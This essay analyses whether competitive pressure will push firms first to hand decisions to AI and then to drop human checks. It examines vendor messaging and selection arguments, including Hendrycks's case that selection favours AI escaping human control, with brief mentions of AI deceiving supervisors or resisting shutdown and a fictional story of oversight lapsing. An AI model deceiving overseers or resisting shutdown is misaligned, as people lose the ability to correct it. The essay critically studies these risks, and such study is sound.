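# Competitive pressure as a shared premise of "adopt AI or die" messaging and AI disempowerment arguments

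## The two narratives and the four claims inside their shared premise

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) and many of the people who warn about its dangers agree that competition will push firms to hand decisions to AI, because firms that do will outcompete firms that refuse. The sellers argue that a firm that adopts AI soon and keeps its people in charge of it will be among the winners. The critics see the same competition as a route to human disempowerment, meaning people's lasting loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. They expect the pressure that brings AI into a firm to later remove the people who supervise it, and eventually leave an economy that no longer responds to what people want.

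Because the two sides share the premise, evidence against it would weaken both. Evidence for it would not necessarily strengthen both, since the premise contains several claims and some of them support only one side.

### One insurer, two stories

At a home insurer that settles claims the usual way, a customer reports a burst pipe, an adjuster looks at the photographs and the policy, someone approves a sum, and the money arrives weeks later. The research firm J.D. Power found in 2025 that US property claims took more than 44 days on average from first notice to final payment, according to EMARKETER's *Hippo debuts AI-driven claims workflow*.

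Now a rival starts settling claims in minutes. The consultancy BCG has asked insurance executives to imagine such a rival as an AI-only firm, run by AI agents with no human employees and charging half the usual premium. The American insurer Lemonade is already a milder version. Its claims bot pays in as little as two seconds, and at the end of 2025 the company was handling roughly 55% of its claims automatically, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K*.

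In a consultant's version of the story, the slow insurer loses customers who compare it with its rival. It cannot match the rival's price either, because its cost per claim stays the same while the rival's falls. Management therefore puts AI agents to work on claims and moves the adjusters to hard cases, such as disputed coverage or a distressed customer. Payments speed up, costs fall and the customers stay. BCG's *AI-First Companies Win the Future* (2026), a guide for property and casualty insurers, tells much the same story. It tells executives that early movers are already pulling ahead and estimates that insurers could save about 20% to 30% of the cost of handling claims. In the guide, agents run each claim from start to finish, while people step in "by exception" and remain the "decision owners".

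A disempowerment writer could accept that whole story and extend it by a few years. The adjusters who handle exceptions are now the slowest and most expensive part of the process, and month after month they approve nearly everything the agents propose. The rival raises its threshold for human review of a claim, and its costs drop again. The insurer raises its own threshold to keep up. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines checks disappearing in this way, "in the name of efficiency", and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control. Eventually agents set the insurer's prices and choose its investments, other agents buy for households, and it becomes hard to say whose wishes the business serves.

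The two stories differ on what happens to the adjuster who handles exceptions. The consultant treats her as a permanent part of the design, while the disempowerment writer treats her as a cost, exposed to the same pressure that removed her colleagues. We can't tell which of them is right from the premise of competitive pressure alone. An insurer gains a competitive advantage by saving her salary, but it is at a disadvantage if it pays invalid claims or refuses valid ones, and she may be the person who prevents those mistakes.

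### AI agents and the people who check them

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent roughly as a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in some environment. A chatbot that explains an insurance policy's wording only produces text, while an agent can open the claim file, look up the policy and order a payment. An agent works in a loop, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) breaks into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome.

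Allianz, the German insurer, uses seven AI agents in Australia to process claims for food that spoils during a power cut. One plans the work and another handles data security. Others check the coverage, confirm that there was a storm, look for fraud and calculate the payout, and the last writes a summary. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the agents finish in less than five minutes, and then a person decides whether to pay.

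That last step is a human check, where a person reviews an AI system's decision and can stop, change or reverse it. Checks can take quite different forms.

- Approval before the act. Nothing happens until a person agrees, as with the spoiled food. This can catch an error before it does harm, but the firm can go no faster than its approvers. Feng and colleagues also point to the risk of rubber-stamping, where an approver who has stopped paying attention signs off on everything.
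- Review of samples afterwards. The system acts alone, and a person later goes through, say, fifty decisions in every thousand. This is cheap and costs no time at the moment of decision. Errors do reach customers first, so it works best where someone can still put them right.
- Power to switch off. Nobody goes through single decisions, but somebody watches the system as a whole and can halt it. At the highest of the five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues describe, an emergency off-switch is the only control the user has left.

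Firms mix these in practice. Lemonade's bot passes a claim to human experts if it lacks the authority to settle it or if the claim raises concerns. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the company sends possible rejections of small Australian claims to experienced handlers, and its managers compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes to catch deviations early. European law combines them too. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the people in charge of an AI system that the EU classes as high-risk can override or reverse its output and can halt it with a stop button.

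An agent's capability does not determine how much a firm lets it do alone. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, because a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. Allianz, for example, fully automated the processing of 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025, but a person decides its Australian food claims, which are mostly for AUD 500 or less. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, which leaves open whether competition will make them so.

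### The four claims

"Competition will force firms to hand decisions to AI" sounds like a single statement. With the consequences that critics attach to it, it contains four:

1. The adoption claim: competition forces firms to use AI, and those that do not lose market share or close.
2. The delegation claim: competition pushes firms beyond using AI as a tool to letting it make decisions.
3. The oversight claim: the same competition makes firms remove human checks on those decisions.
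4. The detachment claim: an economy of such firms stops responding to what people want.

Sellers rely on the adoption claim and, increasingly, the delegation claim, but they mostly assume that the oversight claim is false. The full disempowerment argument depends on all four claims.

Testing the adoption claim means comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not, and seeing which lose customers or close. Impressive technology is not enough evidence on its own. Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q4 Net Loss of $21.7M as Customer Count Grows* (2026) reports that the insurer grew from 2.4 million customers to nearly 3 million during 2025 and still lost $21.7 million in the last quarter. The growth fits the adoption claim, but before counting it as support, one would want to know whether insurers slower to adopt AI lost those customers, and whether AI or something more ordinary, like advertising,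 won them.

A reader can accept all of that and still reject the delegation claim. An insurer might need AI to read invoices and summarise files to keep up with competitors, yet gain nothing by letting it decide who gets paid. Davis (2026), in *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*, reports that some heads of claims departments want this division. Comparing AI users that keep the decisions with those that hand them to AI would test the delegation claim.

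The oversight claim depends on what checks cost, how many expensive mistakes they prevent, and whether rivals that drop them do better. An insurer can delegate ten thousand payouts a day to an AI agent and still have people review a sample every evening. Even a clear fall in the number of checks would not prove the claim. A firm may drop a check because a rival did, or because the agent no longer makes the errors that the check caught. Critics have only the first reason in mind, but the two can look identical from outside the firm.

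The detachment claim concerns the whole economy and requires the largest step. A vending machine operates without a human seller and still sells what people want, because people hold the money. An insurer with no human checks could serve its customers well for the same reason. Detachment also requires a change in people's spending power or in how purchases are chosen. How purchases are chosen has begun to change. Consumers are starting to send their own AI agents to collect quotes and compare premiums, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026). This strengthens a customer's influence on the market if her agent finds the policy she would have picked given enough time, and weakens it if the agent steers her toward whichever insurer pays it a commission.

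The four claims need separate treatment because someone can find each one plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks the adoption claim is 80% likely and gives each later claim an 80% chance if the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

### What competition does to a safeguard

Four terms from economics recur in these arguments. Market selection is the process by which more profitable firms and practices spread, while less profitable ones shrink, close or are replaced by copies of the winners. For example, a bakery with lower costs opens a second shop while its competitor on the same street closes, even if neither baker knows why.

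A race to the bottom is a contest in which each competitor gives up a safeguard to keep pace, so all end up with less protection than they would have chosen together. For example, courier firms cut their drivers' rest breaks one after another to promise faster delivery, until every driver is tired and no firm is ahead. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes AI development as such a race, in which joining may serve each competitor's short-term interest and still leave humanity worse off. If the insurer and its rival are in such a race over their review thresholds, both might welcome a rule that binds them equally.

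An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's action that falls on others, so the firm does not weigh it when deciding what to do. For example, a bar that plays loud music until three in the morning sells more drinks but keeps its neighbours awake.

Market discipline, the pressure from customers, owners, insurers and courts to deliver what people will pay for and avoid harm, pushes the other way. EY's *Why agentic AI will transform insurance claims assessment* describes both market discipline and cost pressure. It states that Australians are wary of AI making claims decisions, but that insurers need it because of skills shortages and rising costs. Competition can therefore also encourage firms to keep checks. If wary customers can tell which insurer still has a person look at their claim, the business this attracts may justify that person's salary.

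Markets do little to discourage externalities, because customers have little reason to punish a firm for harm to strangers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests addressing this with strict legal liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if nobody proves it was careless. Companies would then have reason to reduce risks and buy insurance, and their prices would come closer to the full cost of what they do.

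### Foreseeing losses and being selected

Competition could bring about any of this in two ways. Managers may foresee that they will otherwise lose business and choose to automate. Or some firms may automate for whatever reason, and those firms survive.

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, by the economist Alchian (1950), is the classic account of the second way. It describes thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only travellers still moving are those on that road, who look wise but were lucky. Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Even if no employer changes its workforce when wages rise, firms that use less labour relative to capital have lower costs and a better chance of survival, so the average firm comes to use less labour. Human checks could become rarer in the same way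 if insurers with fewer of them grew faster, even though every insurer might truthfully say in a survey that it would never remove one.

When competitive pressure works through foresight, managers only have to believe in it. A manager who expects a rival to undercut her may automate before she loses any customers, even if the expectation is wrong. In that case, the "adopt AI or die" message helps cause the adoption it predicts. Surveys and board papers are decent evidence about what managers expect, but they provide little evidence about selection, which shows up in closures and market shares.

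Selection can also be slow. In Alchian's simplest version, firms that suffer losses disappear, yet Lemonade reports a history of losses and keeps growing. A firm can keep growing at a loss as long as its investors expect profits later. So for some years, which firms survive may depend more on what investors believe about AI than on what AI does for costs.

Alchian argues that how common a practice becomes depends on the chance that somebody tries it as well as its chance of survival once tried. If the law requires every insurer to keep a person handling rejected claims, and regulators enforce it, no insurer can gain a competitive advantage by doing without one.

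Imitation falls between foresight and selection. Alchian observed that managers who cannot tell what will be profitable copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, partly because copying spares them a decision they could be blamed for. They may copy the wrong thing. For example, an insurer could install the same claims bot as a fast-growing rival when the rival's growth came from cheap pet policies.

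The sections below cover the evidence on the four claims in this order: what sellers and consultants tell firms, the theoretical arguments and the replies to them, formal models, experiments with AI agents in simulated markets, surveys and statistics, and the record of real firms. The documents mostly show what managers hear and come to expect, so evidence of selection has to come from which firms grew and which closed.

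## What AI sellers, consultants and executives tell firms

Most people who write to managers about AI also want to sell them something. Nearly all of them make the adoption claim and many add the delegation claim, but they differ more than their slogans suggest. Some are reassuring about human checks, some are openly worried, and some never mention the subject.

### BCG's insurer with no employees

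In *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*, six BCG consultants (Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues, 2025) ask an insurance executive to imagine waking up to news that an AI-only insurer has launched with half-price premiums. In this scenario, the share price of the executive's company collapses within hours, before any customer has had time to leave. The consultants acknowledge that no such insurer exists and that they don't know whether it is five years away or fifteen.

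They expect it to beat ordinary firms on cost, service and adaptability. It would pay for computing instead of wages and offices, and they estimate that the price of using AI models falls about tenfold a year. Their example is Devin, a coding agent that costs $9 an hour, compared with $30 to $75 for a human programmer. That comparison leaves out how much usable code each produces in an hour and the cost of having someone check Devin's. On service, they report that some insurers already process claims more than 50 times faster with AI, citing a 2024 blog post by Inoxoft, a software company.

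Adaptability is the most speculative of the advantages BCG describes and the most relevant to human checks. An AI-only firm could copy agents when demand rises, delete them when it falls and reset its strategy every week. Every agent would immediately carry out the AI chief executive's decisions, with "perfect alignment and zero resistance". In an ordinary insurer, some of that resistance comes from adjusters who refuse to apply a bad rule, so part of the advantage comes from removing the people who could object.

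Lukic and colleagues also describe obstacles to AI-only firms. Agents still struggle to coordinate with each other, keep track of a large company's records and deal with outsiders, and robots lack dexterity. No jurisdiction recognises an AI system as a legal person, so it cannot lead a company or sign binding documents, and they expect human founders to keep those responsibilities for the foreseeable future. Customers may also boycott such firms. Lukic and colleagues therefore expect AI-only firms to appear first in fields like software and algorithmic trading.

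They doubt that the technical hurdles will last, because the time leading models could work alone grew from about one hour in May 2025 to more than 30 hours that September. But elsewhere in the article they credit Anthropic's Opus 4, released that May, with seven hours. From that starting point, the increase was still fast, at about fourfold.

Their advice to existing firms has three parts:

1. Become "AI-first" by rebuilding whole workflows around agents. In sales, for instance, agents would research prospects, draft messages and schedule calls, while people close the deals.
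2. Make the most of what people still do better, such as choosing among AI-generated ideas or comforting a patient. The authors warn that these strengths may not last.
3. Sell services to the AI-only firms. An established company could run their factories, vouch for their promises to customers or oversee their ethics.

### What BCG concedes to the critics

Near the end, Lukic and colleagues ask whether society wants AI-only firms. They mention mass job losses, political instability and "catastrophic AI misalignment", meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. They think these could make people lose control of large parts of the economy. This is close to the detachment claim, though they present it as a risk and not a forecast.

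They also see "enormous competitive incentives" to build such firms anyway. They say this is because many of the most valuable companies have staked their fortunes on the wide adoption of AI agents, and because countries fear falling behind each other. The first is pressure on companies to sell AI, which reaches an insurer only indirectly, through marketing, investment and cheaper products.

BCG responds to the danger by asking business leaders to foster a public debate, while advising each of them to try out new agents before their peers do. This may be consistent, since one insurer that holds back does not stop the others. But it fits the pattern of a race to the bottom, because consultants are advising each firm to take a step that they doubt all firms should take together.

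Human checks appear mostly in the third part of the advice, as something for established firms to sell. A company might audit an AI-only lender for fairness, or employ licensed clinicians to review the decisions of an AI-only health firm. BCG expects demand for these checks to come from choice or regulation. If patients and courts insist on a clinician, human checks could survive in an economy of firms with no employees. But the AI-only firm would choose and pay its own reviewer, and a lenient reviewer would probably be cheaper and faster. BCG's idea of a guarantor seems more reliable. An established insurer that promised to honour a newcomer's policies would lose its own money if the newcomer's AI agents decided badly, so it would have a reason to check them properly.

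### Microsoft's frontier firm

Lukic and colleagues present the AI-only firm as the next step after the "frontier firm", a term from Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) for a company built around teams of people and AI agents. In Microsoft's account, workers first get AI assistants, then agents join teams and take on specific tasks, and finally agents run whole business processes while people set the direction and check in as needed. Microsoft expects every organisation to be on this path within two to five years and tells them to "adapt or risk being left behind".

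Microsoft calls the result "AI-operated but human-led". In some functions, it expects agents to handle most tasks from start to finish, with human oversight only for high-stakes or nuanced decisions. It also warns that people who supervise too many agents can no longer exercise judgement, which puts the business at risk. This risk gives firms a commercial reason to keep human checks, which is more durable than a general promise that people will lead.

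Microsoft's evidence for the benefits is weaker. It surveyed 31,000 workers in 31 countries and identified 844 leaders whose companies counted as frontier firms. Of these leaders, 71% said their company was thriving, against 39% of workers globally. This compares leaders at one group of firms with workers everywhere. To count as a frontier firm, a company also needed a leader who believed that agents were key to getting a return on AI, so the group included only leaders who were enthusiastic about agents.

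A year later, in Microsoft's *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026), marketing executive Jared Spataro described four ways of working with AI. They range from a person writing and asking AI for help to a person designing a system of agents that reports only exceptions. Spataro said that human involvement "changes shape" but does not disappear, and that firms should not hand every task to such a system. He also said that firms which reorganise now will become harder to catch, and then presented new features of Microsoft's agent products.

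Supervision by exception works only if the agents recognise the exceptions. An agent that confidently misreads an insurance policy won't flag the claim, so the person responsible never sees it. A firm can reduce this risk by also reviewing a random sample of the decisions the agents didn't flag.

Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026) reports that by November 2026, customers had more than 50 million agents on Agent 365, Microsoft's platform for managing them. Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Focuses on Building Complete Enterprise AI Stack* (2026) reports that chief executive Satya Nadella used the event to present security agents that work at machine speed with the customer "always in control". Microsoft therefore already earns money from both delegating work to agents and overseeing them, much as BCG suggests incumbents should. But a dashboard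 that tracks thousands of agents gives humans a check on them only if someone looks at it and can intervene in time.

### Hidary, Kaufman and Dorsey

Jack Hidary states the adoption claim most bluntly. He is chief executive of SandboxAQ, an AI company that Google's parent Alphabet spun off in 2022. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said in an interview published by NDTV (2026) that companies that embrace AI will grow and those that don't will die. He calls this "AI or Die", which is also the title of his book, on sale through SandboxAQ's *Yale CEO Summit* page.

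Hidary's examples were faster drug discovery and better catalysts for the energy industry, both close to what his company sells. He named no company that had failed for lack of AI. SandboxAQ (2026) later explained the slogan as "a competitiveness framing", in which organisations that don't adopt AI fall behind. That is a much weaker claim than the slogan, because a firm can lag for decades and stay in business. Hidary also calls only for adopting AI, and a drug company can use AI to design molecules while its chemists still decide which ones to test.

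"Adapt or die" is often a journalist's phrase. It appears in Fortune's headline for *The AI era has a message for every CEO* (Nolan, 2026), an interview with Micha Kaufman, who runs the freelance marketplace Fiverr. Kaufman himself warned his staff in a 2025 memo that AI was coming for their jobs and his. He advised other chief executives to use AI themselves before preaching about it. *Workers Face a 'Darwinian Moment'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, similarly spoke of a "Darwinian moment", though he favoured retraining over layoffs. Both were mainly warning people about their jobs, and an employee can lose a job to AI even at a firm that faces no threat.

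In February 2026, Jack Dorsey cut the staff of Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, he argued that a much smaller team with AI tools could do more and do it better. He predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year, and wrote that he would rather act on his own terms than be forced to react. He was responding to competitive pressure that he expected. Block's finance chief similarly told Fortune (2026) that the company chose one bold restructuring over a series of smaller, reactive cuts.

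As evidence, Dorsey pointed to a strong 2025, when growth in gross profit rose from 9% in the first quarter to 24% in the last. Block had more than 10,000 people that year, so those results don't show how it will perform with a smaller staff. There are also other explanations for the cuts. Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026), and Bloomberg Opinion (2026) blamed wider problems, including overexpansion during the pandemic.

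Dorsey's letter put AI at the core of how Block makes decisions and did not mention human checks. He addressed them a month later in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay with Roelof Botha of the venture capital firm Sequoia. They want an AI model of the whole company to do the coordinating that middle managers do now. In one of their examples, the system detects that a restaurant is about to run short of cash, prepares a loan and offers it before the owner asks. People would still make the decisions that the model "shouldn't make on its own", especially ethical, novel and high-stakes ones.

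The essay treats managers mainly as people who pass on information. But a manager who passes a decision up the chain can also stop it. There is a hint of this in Dorsey and Botha's own history, which traces the first company organisation chart to an American railroad in the 1850s, when train collisions were killing people.

### The message in autumn 2026

In the autumn, Mohammed Amin, a senior vice president at the computer maker Dell, said at Dell's own forum that companies "will struggle to survive" if they don't redesign their work around AI, according to The Citizen's *AI will transform jobs and economies or leave SA Behind, warns executive*. Messer (2026), in *76% of executives think their companies are AI leaders. Only 10% are*, calls AI adoption "K-shaped", with one group of firms rising as the other sinks. Messer co-founded Collective[i], which sells AI to sales teams.

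Some consultants also advised firms on what to delegate to AI. Joachim De Vos, founder of the consultancy TomorrowLab, wants every company to work out which tasks AI can do alone, which it should share with people and which people should keep, according to Arab News' *AI takes center stage at Al-Eqtisadiah’s inaugural annual forum*.

Others say firms must adopt AI but admit that the gains are hard to find. In AlixPartners' *Beyond AI Adoption* (2026), the consultant Philipp Meske calls AI "inevitable" but concedes that its effect on company profits is often hard to see. Legal 500's *Practical AI For CEOs 2026* (2026), a playbook for executives, reports that nearly nine in ten executives have seen no difference in productivity from AI over three years. It also warns that only two of the ten largest American companies of 2000 are still in the top ten, and attributes this to the others' failure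 to adapt. However, General Motors, Ford and IBM were on the 2000 list and are still in business.

The most direct support for part of the oversight claim came from the security industry. Nidhi Aggarwal, product chief at the security company HackerOne, told IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026) that agents will move too fast for firms to rely on a "human in the loop". She would have people oversee the safeguards instead of each decision. Her argument is about the speed of agents, and it applies to competition only if firms that slow their agents down lose business. In the same article, Tim Chang, an executive at Thales, describes customers who "don't deploy" because they lack an answer to some security problems, so at least some firms evidently feel free to wait.

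| Who | Claims | Human checks | Evidence offered | What their firm sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukic and colleagues | Adoption and delegation; the other two as risks | A service that others could sell | Investment figures, vendor prices, an imagined insurer | Consulting, technology, new ventures |
| Microsoft | Adoption and delegation | People lead and handle important decisions | Its own survey and usage data | AI assistants, agents and tools to manage them |
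| Hidary, in NDTV | Adoption | No mention | Examples from medicine and energy | AI for science and security |
| Kaufman, in Nolan | Adoption, mainly by workers | No mention | His own judgement | A marketplace for freelancers |
| Dorsey, in Block's letter | Adoption and delegation | No mention | Results from before the cuts | Payments, lending and AI tools for merchants |
| Dorsey and Botha | Adoption and delegation | People keep ethical, novel and high-stakes decisions | Block's plans and a history of management | Financial services; venture capital |
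| Amin, in The Citizen | Adoption | No mention | None | Computers and servers |
| Aggarwal, in IT Brew | Delegation and part of oversight | People oversee safeguards, not each decision | The speed of agents | Security services |

### Does the message create the pressure it describes?

A forecast that rivals will automate can push managers to automate first, and the message reaches people who don't sell AI. In *Will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?* (2026), Oliver Kharraz, who runs the doctor-booking service Zocdoc, describes sending his leadership team a memo in October titled "The AI Agents are Coming (Faster Than You Think)". Peter Cappelli, a management professor, complained to Nolan that too many executives listen to the people who built the AI tools, who are not experts in business.

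Some of the evidence in these warnings also comes from companies that sell AI. BCG starts from Microsoft's forecast. Raconteur, a business publication, warns firms against being "outpaced" and takes its figure for how many organisations use agents in multi-stage work from Anthropic, which sells the Claude models.

Investors can press a firm to adopt AI before its customers do. Nolan cites a poll in which 79% of US chief executives thought they could lose their jobs within two years if AI brought no measurable gains. Those executives have a reason to automate regardless of what customers want. Block's share price is a poor guide to whether investors reward the AI explanation itself, because the company raised its profit forecast in the same letter that announced the cuts, and eliminating 4,000 salaries raises profits whatever the reason.

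A message that persuades an insurer to buy AI agents can't easily make a household leave an insurer that has none, because the household compares prices and service. If the pressure were only a belief, firms that adopted AI should do no better than similar firms that didn't, and some should give up when the results disappoint, as some firms have. If the pressure is real, slow adopters should lose customers even when their investors are patient. Dorsey's one-year forecast also has a deadline, February 2027.

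How the pressure began matters less for the oversight claim. If two insurers each cut their reviews because they expect the other to, customers lose the protection even if neither insurer needed the savings. But a race driven by expectations should be easier to stop. Good evidence that the reviews pay for themselves might be enough, without a rule that binds both insurers. Disempowerment writers are open to the same charge as the sellers, because they also tell managers that firms with strict human oversight will fall behind.

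### What a seller's interest proves

A seller's claim that firms must adopt AI to survive may be true, but hearing it is weak evidence because the seller would probably make it either way. The claim has to be checked against direct evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a consultancy would urge firms to adopt AI with 95% probability if the claim were true and 90% if it were false. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely should then raise that to only about 51% on hearing the advice. Ten articles giving the same advice add little more evidence than one if they draw on each other's figures.

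Statements deserve more weight when the speaker has something to lose by making them. Dorsey's decision to cut 4,000 jobs suggests he believed his forecast, unless he needed the cuts anyway. BCG's admission that AI-only firms might cause people to lose control of the economy is awkward for a firm that tells clients to become AI-first. Meske's admission about profits is less awkward than it looks, because a company that has bought AI and seen no return is a good customer for a consultant who helps companies transform.

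The sellers' reassurance deserves the same skepticism as their warnings. A manager who fears losing control of her company is less likely to buy AI agents, so a company that sells them has a reason to promise that people will stay in charge, whether or not competition will allow it.

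## The argument that natural selection favours AI without human checks

A company's promise to keep people in charge of its AI agents won't last if firms that keep such promises lose to firms that don't. Whether they would lose is a question about market selection, which economists have debated since the 1950s. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied similar reasoning to AI systems themselves and concluded that selection would probably favour systems that escape human control.

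### Selection among firms

Alchian's lucky travellers from Chicago illustrate a fairly modest claim in his 1950 article, that a firm survives if it makes some profit, even if it could make more. Its survival depends on how it does against its actual competitors. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. If every home insurer pays people to review claims, none loses business because of it, even if all could save money by stopping.

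Milton Friedman made the stronger claim in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that firms behave as if they had calculated how to maximise profit, much as a tree's leaves grow as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as it could. He didn't think managers actually do these calculations; they may act from habit or even at random. But a firm whose behaviour happens to come close to maximising profit gains the money to expand, while other firms lose money and survive only with outside funding.

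If Friedman is right, competition should remove a human reviewer whose salary even slightly exceeds the losses she prevents, but if only Alchian is right, she can stay until some competitor tries going without reviewers and does better.

Edith Penrose had already objected to this reasoning in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). She argued that biologists explain much of what animals do by traits they inherit and can't choose, but people who run firms make plans. Treating an innovation as a chance mutation leaves out why somebody attempted it. She also argued that firms can change the conditions they compete under. For example, an insurer that fears a race to drop reviews can lobby for a law that requires them. Alchian replied that his argument didn't depend on the biology, which is fair, since the example of travellers leaving Chicago doesn't involve reproduction. But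 Penrose's point about planning has returned in almost the same form in the dispute about AI.

In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Sidney Winter identified a different gap in the argument. Selection can spread a practice only if firms that have it keep it as they grow. If an insurer expands because it reviews carefully, but then starts reviewing carelessly, its growth hasn't made careful reviewing more common. Winter and Richard Nelson later called a firm's lasting habits its routines, and gave them roughly the role that genes have in biology.

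AI could make routines much easier to pass on. When an experienced adjuster retires, the insurer loses part of her judgement, and a new branch has to train its own staff. But an insurer can copy an AI agent's software and instructions exactly to a hundred branches in an afternoon. Winter's condition is therefore easier to meet in a firm run by AI agents than in the firms he wrote about.

### Hendrycks's argument

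Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* runs roughly like this:

1. Natural selection occurs in any population whose members vary, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates.
2. AI systems will meet these conditions.
3. Competition between companies and between countries will make this selection strong enough to outweigh much of what people do to keep AI safe.
4. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
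5. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and people could lose control of them.

The three conditions in the first premise come from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin.

- Variation. Companies adapt AI systems to different jobs and give them different goals and limits.
- Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention. Developers build new systems out of old ones and reuse designs and training data. The copies don't have to be exact, because some resemblance between one version and the next is enough.
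- Differential success. Some systems spread further than others. They may be cheaper or more accurate, but they may also only seem useful, or be hard to switch off. If an insurer has to drop one of two claims agents, it will probably keep the one that its payment system and customer records depend on.

Few people in this debate deny that AI can meet these three conditions, but the conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks's examples include web browsers. Chrome spread at the expense of Internet Explorer, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the technology behind Chrome. Browsers meet the conditions but haven't taken control of anything, so the conditions alone can't be enough to make AI dangerous. Hendrycks argues that AI agents, unlike browsers, can act on the world and adapt their behaviour.

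He also uses "selfish" in a technical sense, to describe a system whose behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends this. By his definition, an AI system that automates a task and leaves people jobless is selfish. This makes the fourth premise easier to accept but the conclusion less alarming, because a washing machine that replaced laundry workers would also be selfish in this sense. Deceiving a supervisor or resisting a shutdown would be much worse, but showing that AI systems would do either requires a separate argument.

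### What the Price equation can and can't show

Hendrycks supports Lewontin's conditions with an equation that George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average of some characteristic changes in a population:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w_i \, \Delta z_i)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z_i$ is how much of the characteristic member $i$ has, $w_i$ is the factor by which that member multiplies or grows, and $\bar w$ is the average of those factors. The covariance term measures selection, and it is positive if members with more of the characteristic grow faster. The other term measures change within members, such as when a firm alters its policy.

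For example, two insurers might handle the same number of claims. People review 80% of claims at the careful insurer and 20% at the hasty one, so the average is 50%. Over a year, the careful insurer stays the same size and the hasty one grows by half. People now review 44% of all claims, although neither insurer has changed its policy, so the selection term is −6 percentage points.

If the careful insurer reacts to its rival's growth by cutting its own reviews to 60% of claims, the average falls by another 8 points, to 36%. In this example, imitation removes more checks than selection does.

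The change term can also raise the average review rate. If the careful insurer keeps reviewing 80% and a new law makes the hasty one review 60%, the average rises to 68%, even though the hasty insurer still grew faster. Penrose's objection fits here, since planning, lobbying and regulation all work through the change term.

The equation is true of any population because it is a way of accounting for change, so it can't be used to establish whether insurers with fewer checks grow faster. If customers left the hasty insurer, the equation would still hold, with a positive selection term. It doesn't identify the reason for the growth either, and in an appendix Hendrycks adds the requirement that the characteristic itself be partly responsible for the success. He writes that once the basic conditions hold, only the intensity of selection remains in question. For human checks, the direction is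 also in question, and the intensity depends partly on how fast real markets shrink weaker firms, which economists can measure.

### Weaker limits and months without a correction

Hendrycks has two main reasons for thinking that selection will work against human control. One is that agents with weaker limits have more options. An agent told never to break the law must pass up some profitable actions that are open to an agent told not to get caught. Extra options can't make an agent's best option worse, so the less scrupulous agent should generally do better.

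That reasoning assumes that everyone else treats both agents the same way. A broker who learns that an insurer's agent refuses valid claims whenever it can get away with it will send clients elsewhere. A strict limit can therefore be worth money, as long as outsiders can verify it. Hendrycks's argument is most convincing where they can't, and a household choosing an insurer usually can't find out what instructions the insurer's agents follow.

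His other reason is that people carefully inspect an AI system's output at first, but after months or years without a needed correction, the firm drops the inspection to save money. This can happen even if nobody is reckless and the AI isn't selfish.

But months without a correction could mean that the agent has stopped making mistakes, that the reviewer has stopped noticing them, or that the mistakes are rare and very expensive. If an agent makes a $500,000 error once in every 10,000 claims and a review costs $10, the error costs $50 per claim on average, so a reviewer who reliably catches it is well worth paying. Yet there is about a 74% chance that 3,000 claims in a row contain no such error. A manager who cancels the reviews after 3,000 clean claims will probably seem to have made a good decision at first, and her competitors may copy her before the loss occurs.

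Market selection would eventually punish her if the insurer bears that loss and better-run rivals remain to take its customers. It works much less well if its rivals have all cancelled their reviews too, or if someone else bears the loss.

### The cost of waiting for approval

Human checks take time, so they can lose business even when they work perfectly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) illustrates this with a fictional story, "The Production Web", adapted from work by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. An automated steel manufacturer needs iron ore and asks hundreds of suppliers for quotes. Most suppliers need hours or days, because their staff have to check the inventory and consult managers. A few have automated systems that answer in seconds. Within months, the steelmaker buys only from those few.

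Managers at the automated firms try to check purchases, but the system places hundreds of orders while they are still reviewing the first batch. They can't slow it down, because competitors' systems react to the market immediately. A chief executive who insists on human approval needs hours for deals that her competitors close in minutes, and her shareholders revolt. The company still has a "human in the loop" policy but no longer follows it.

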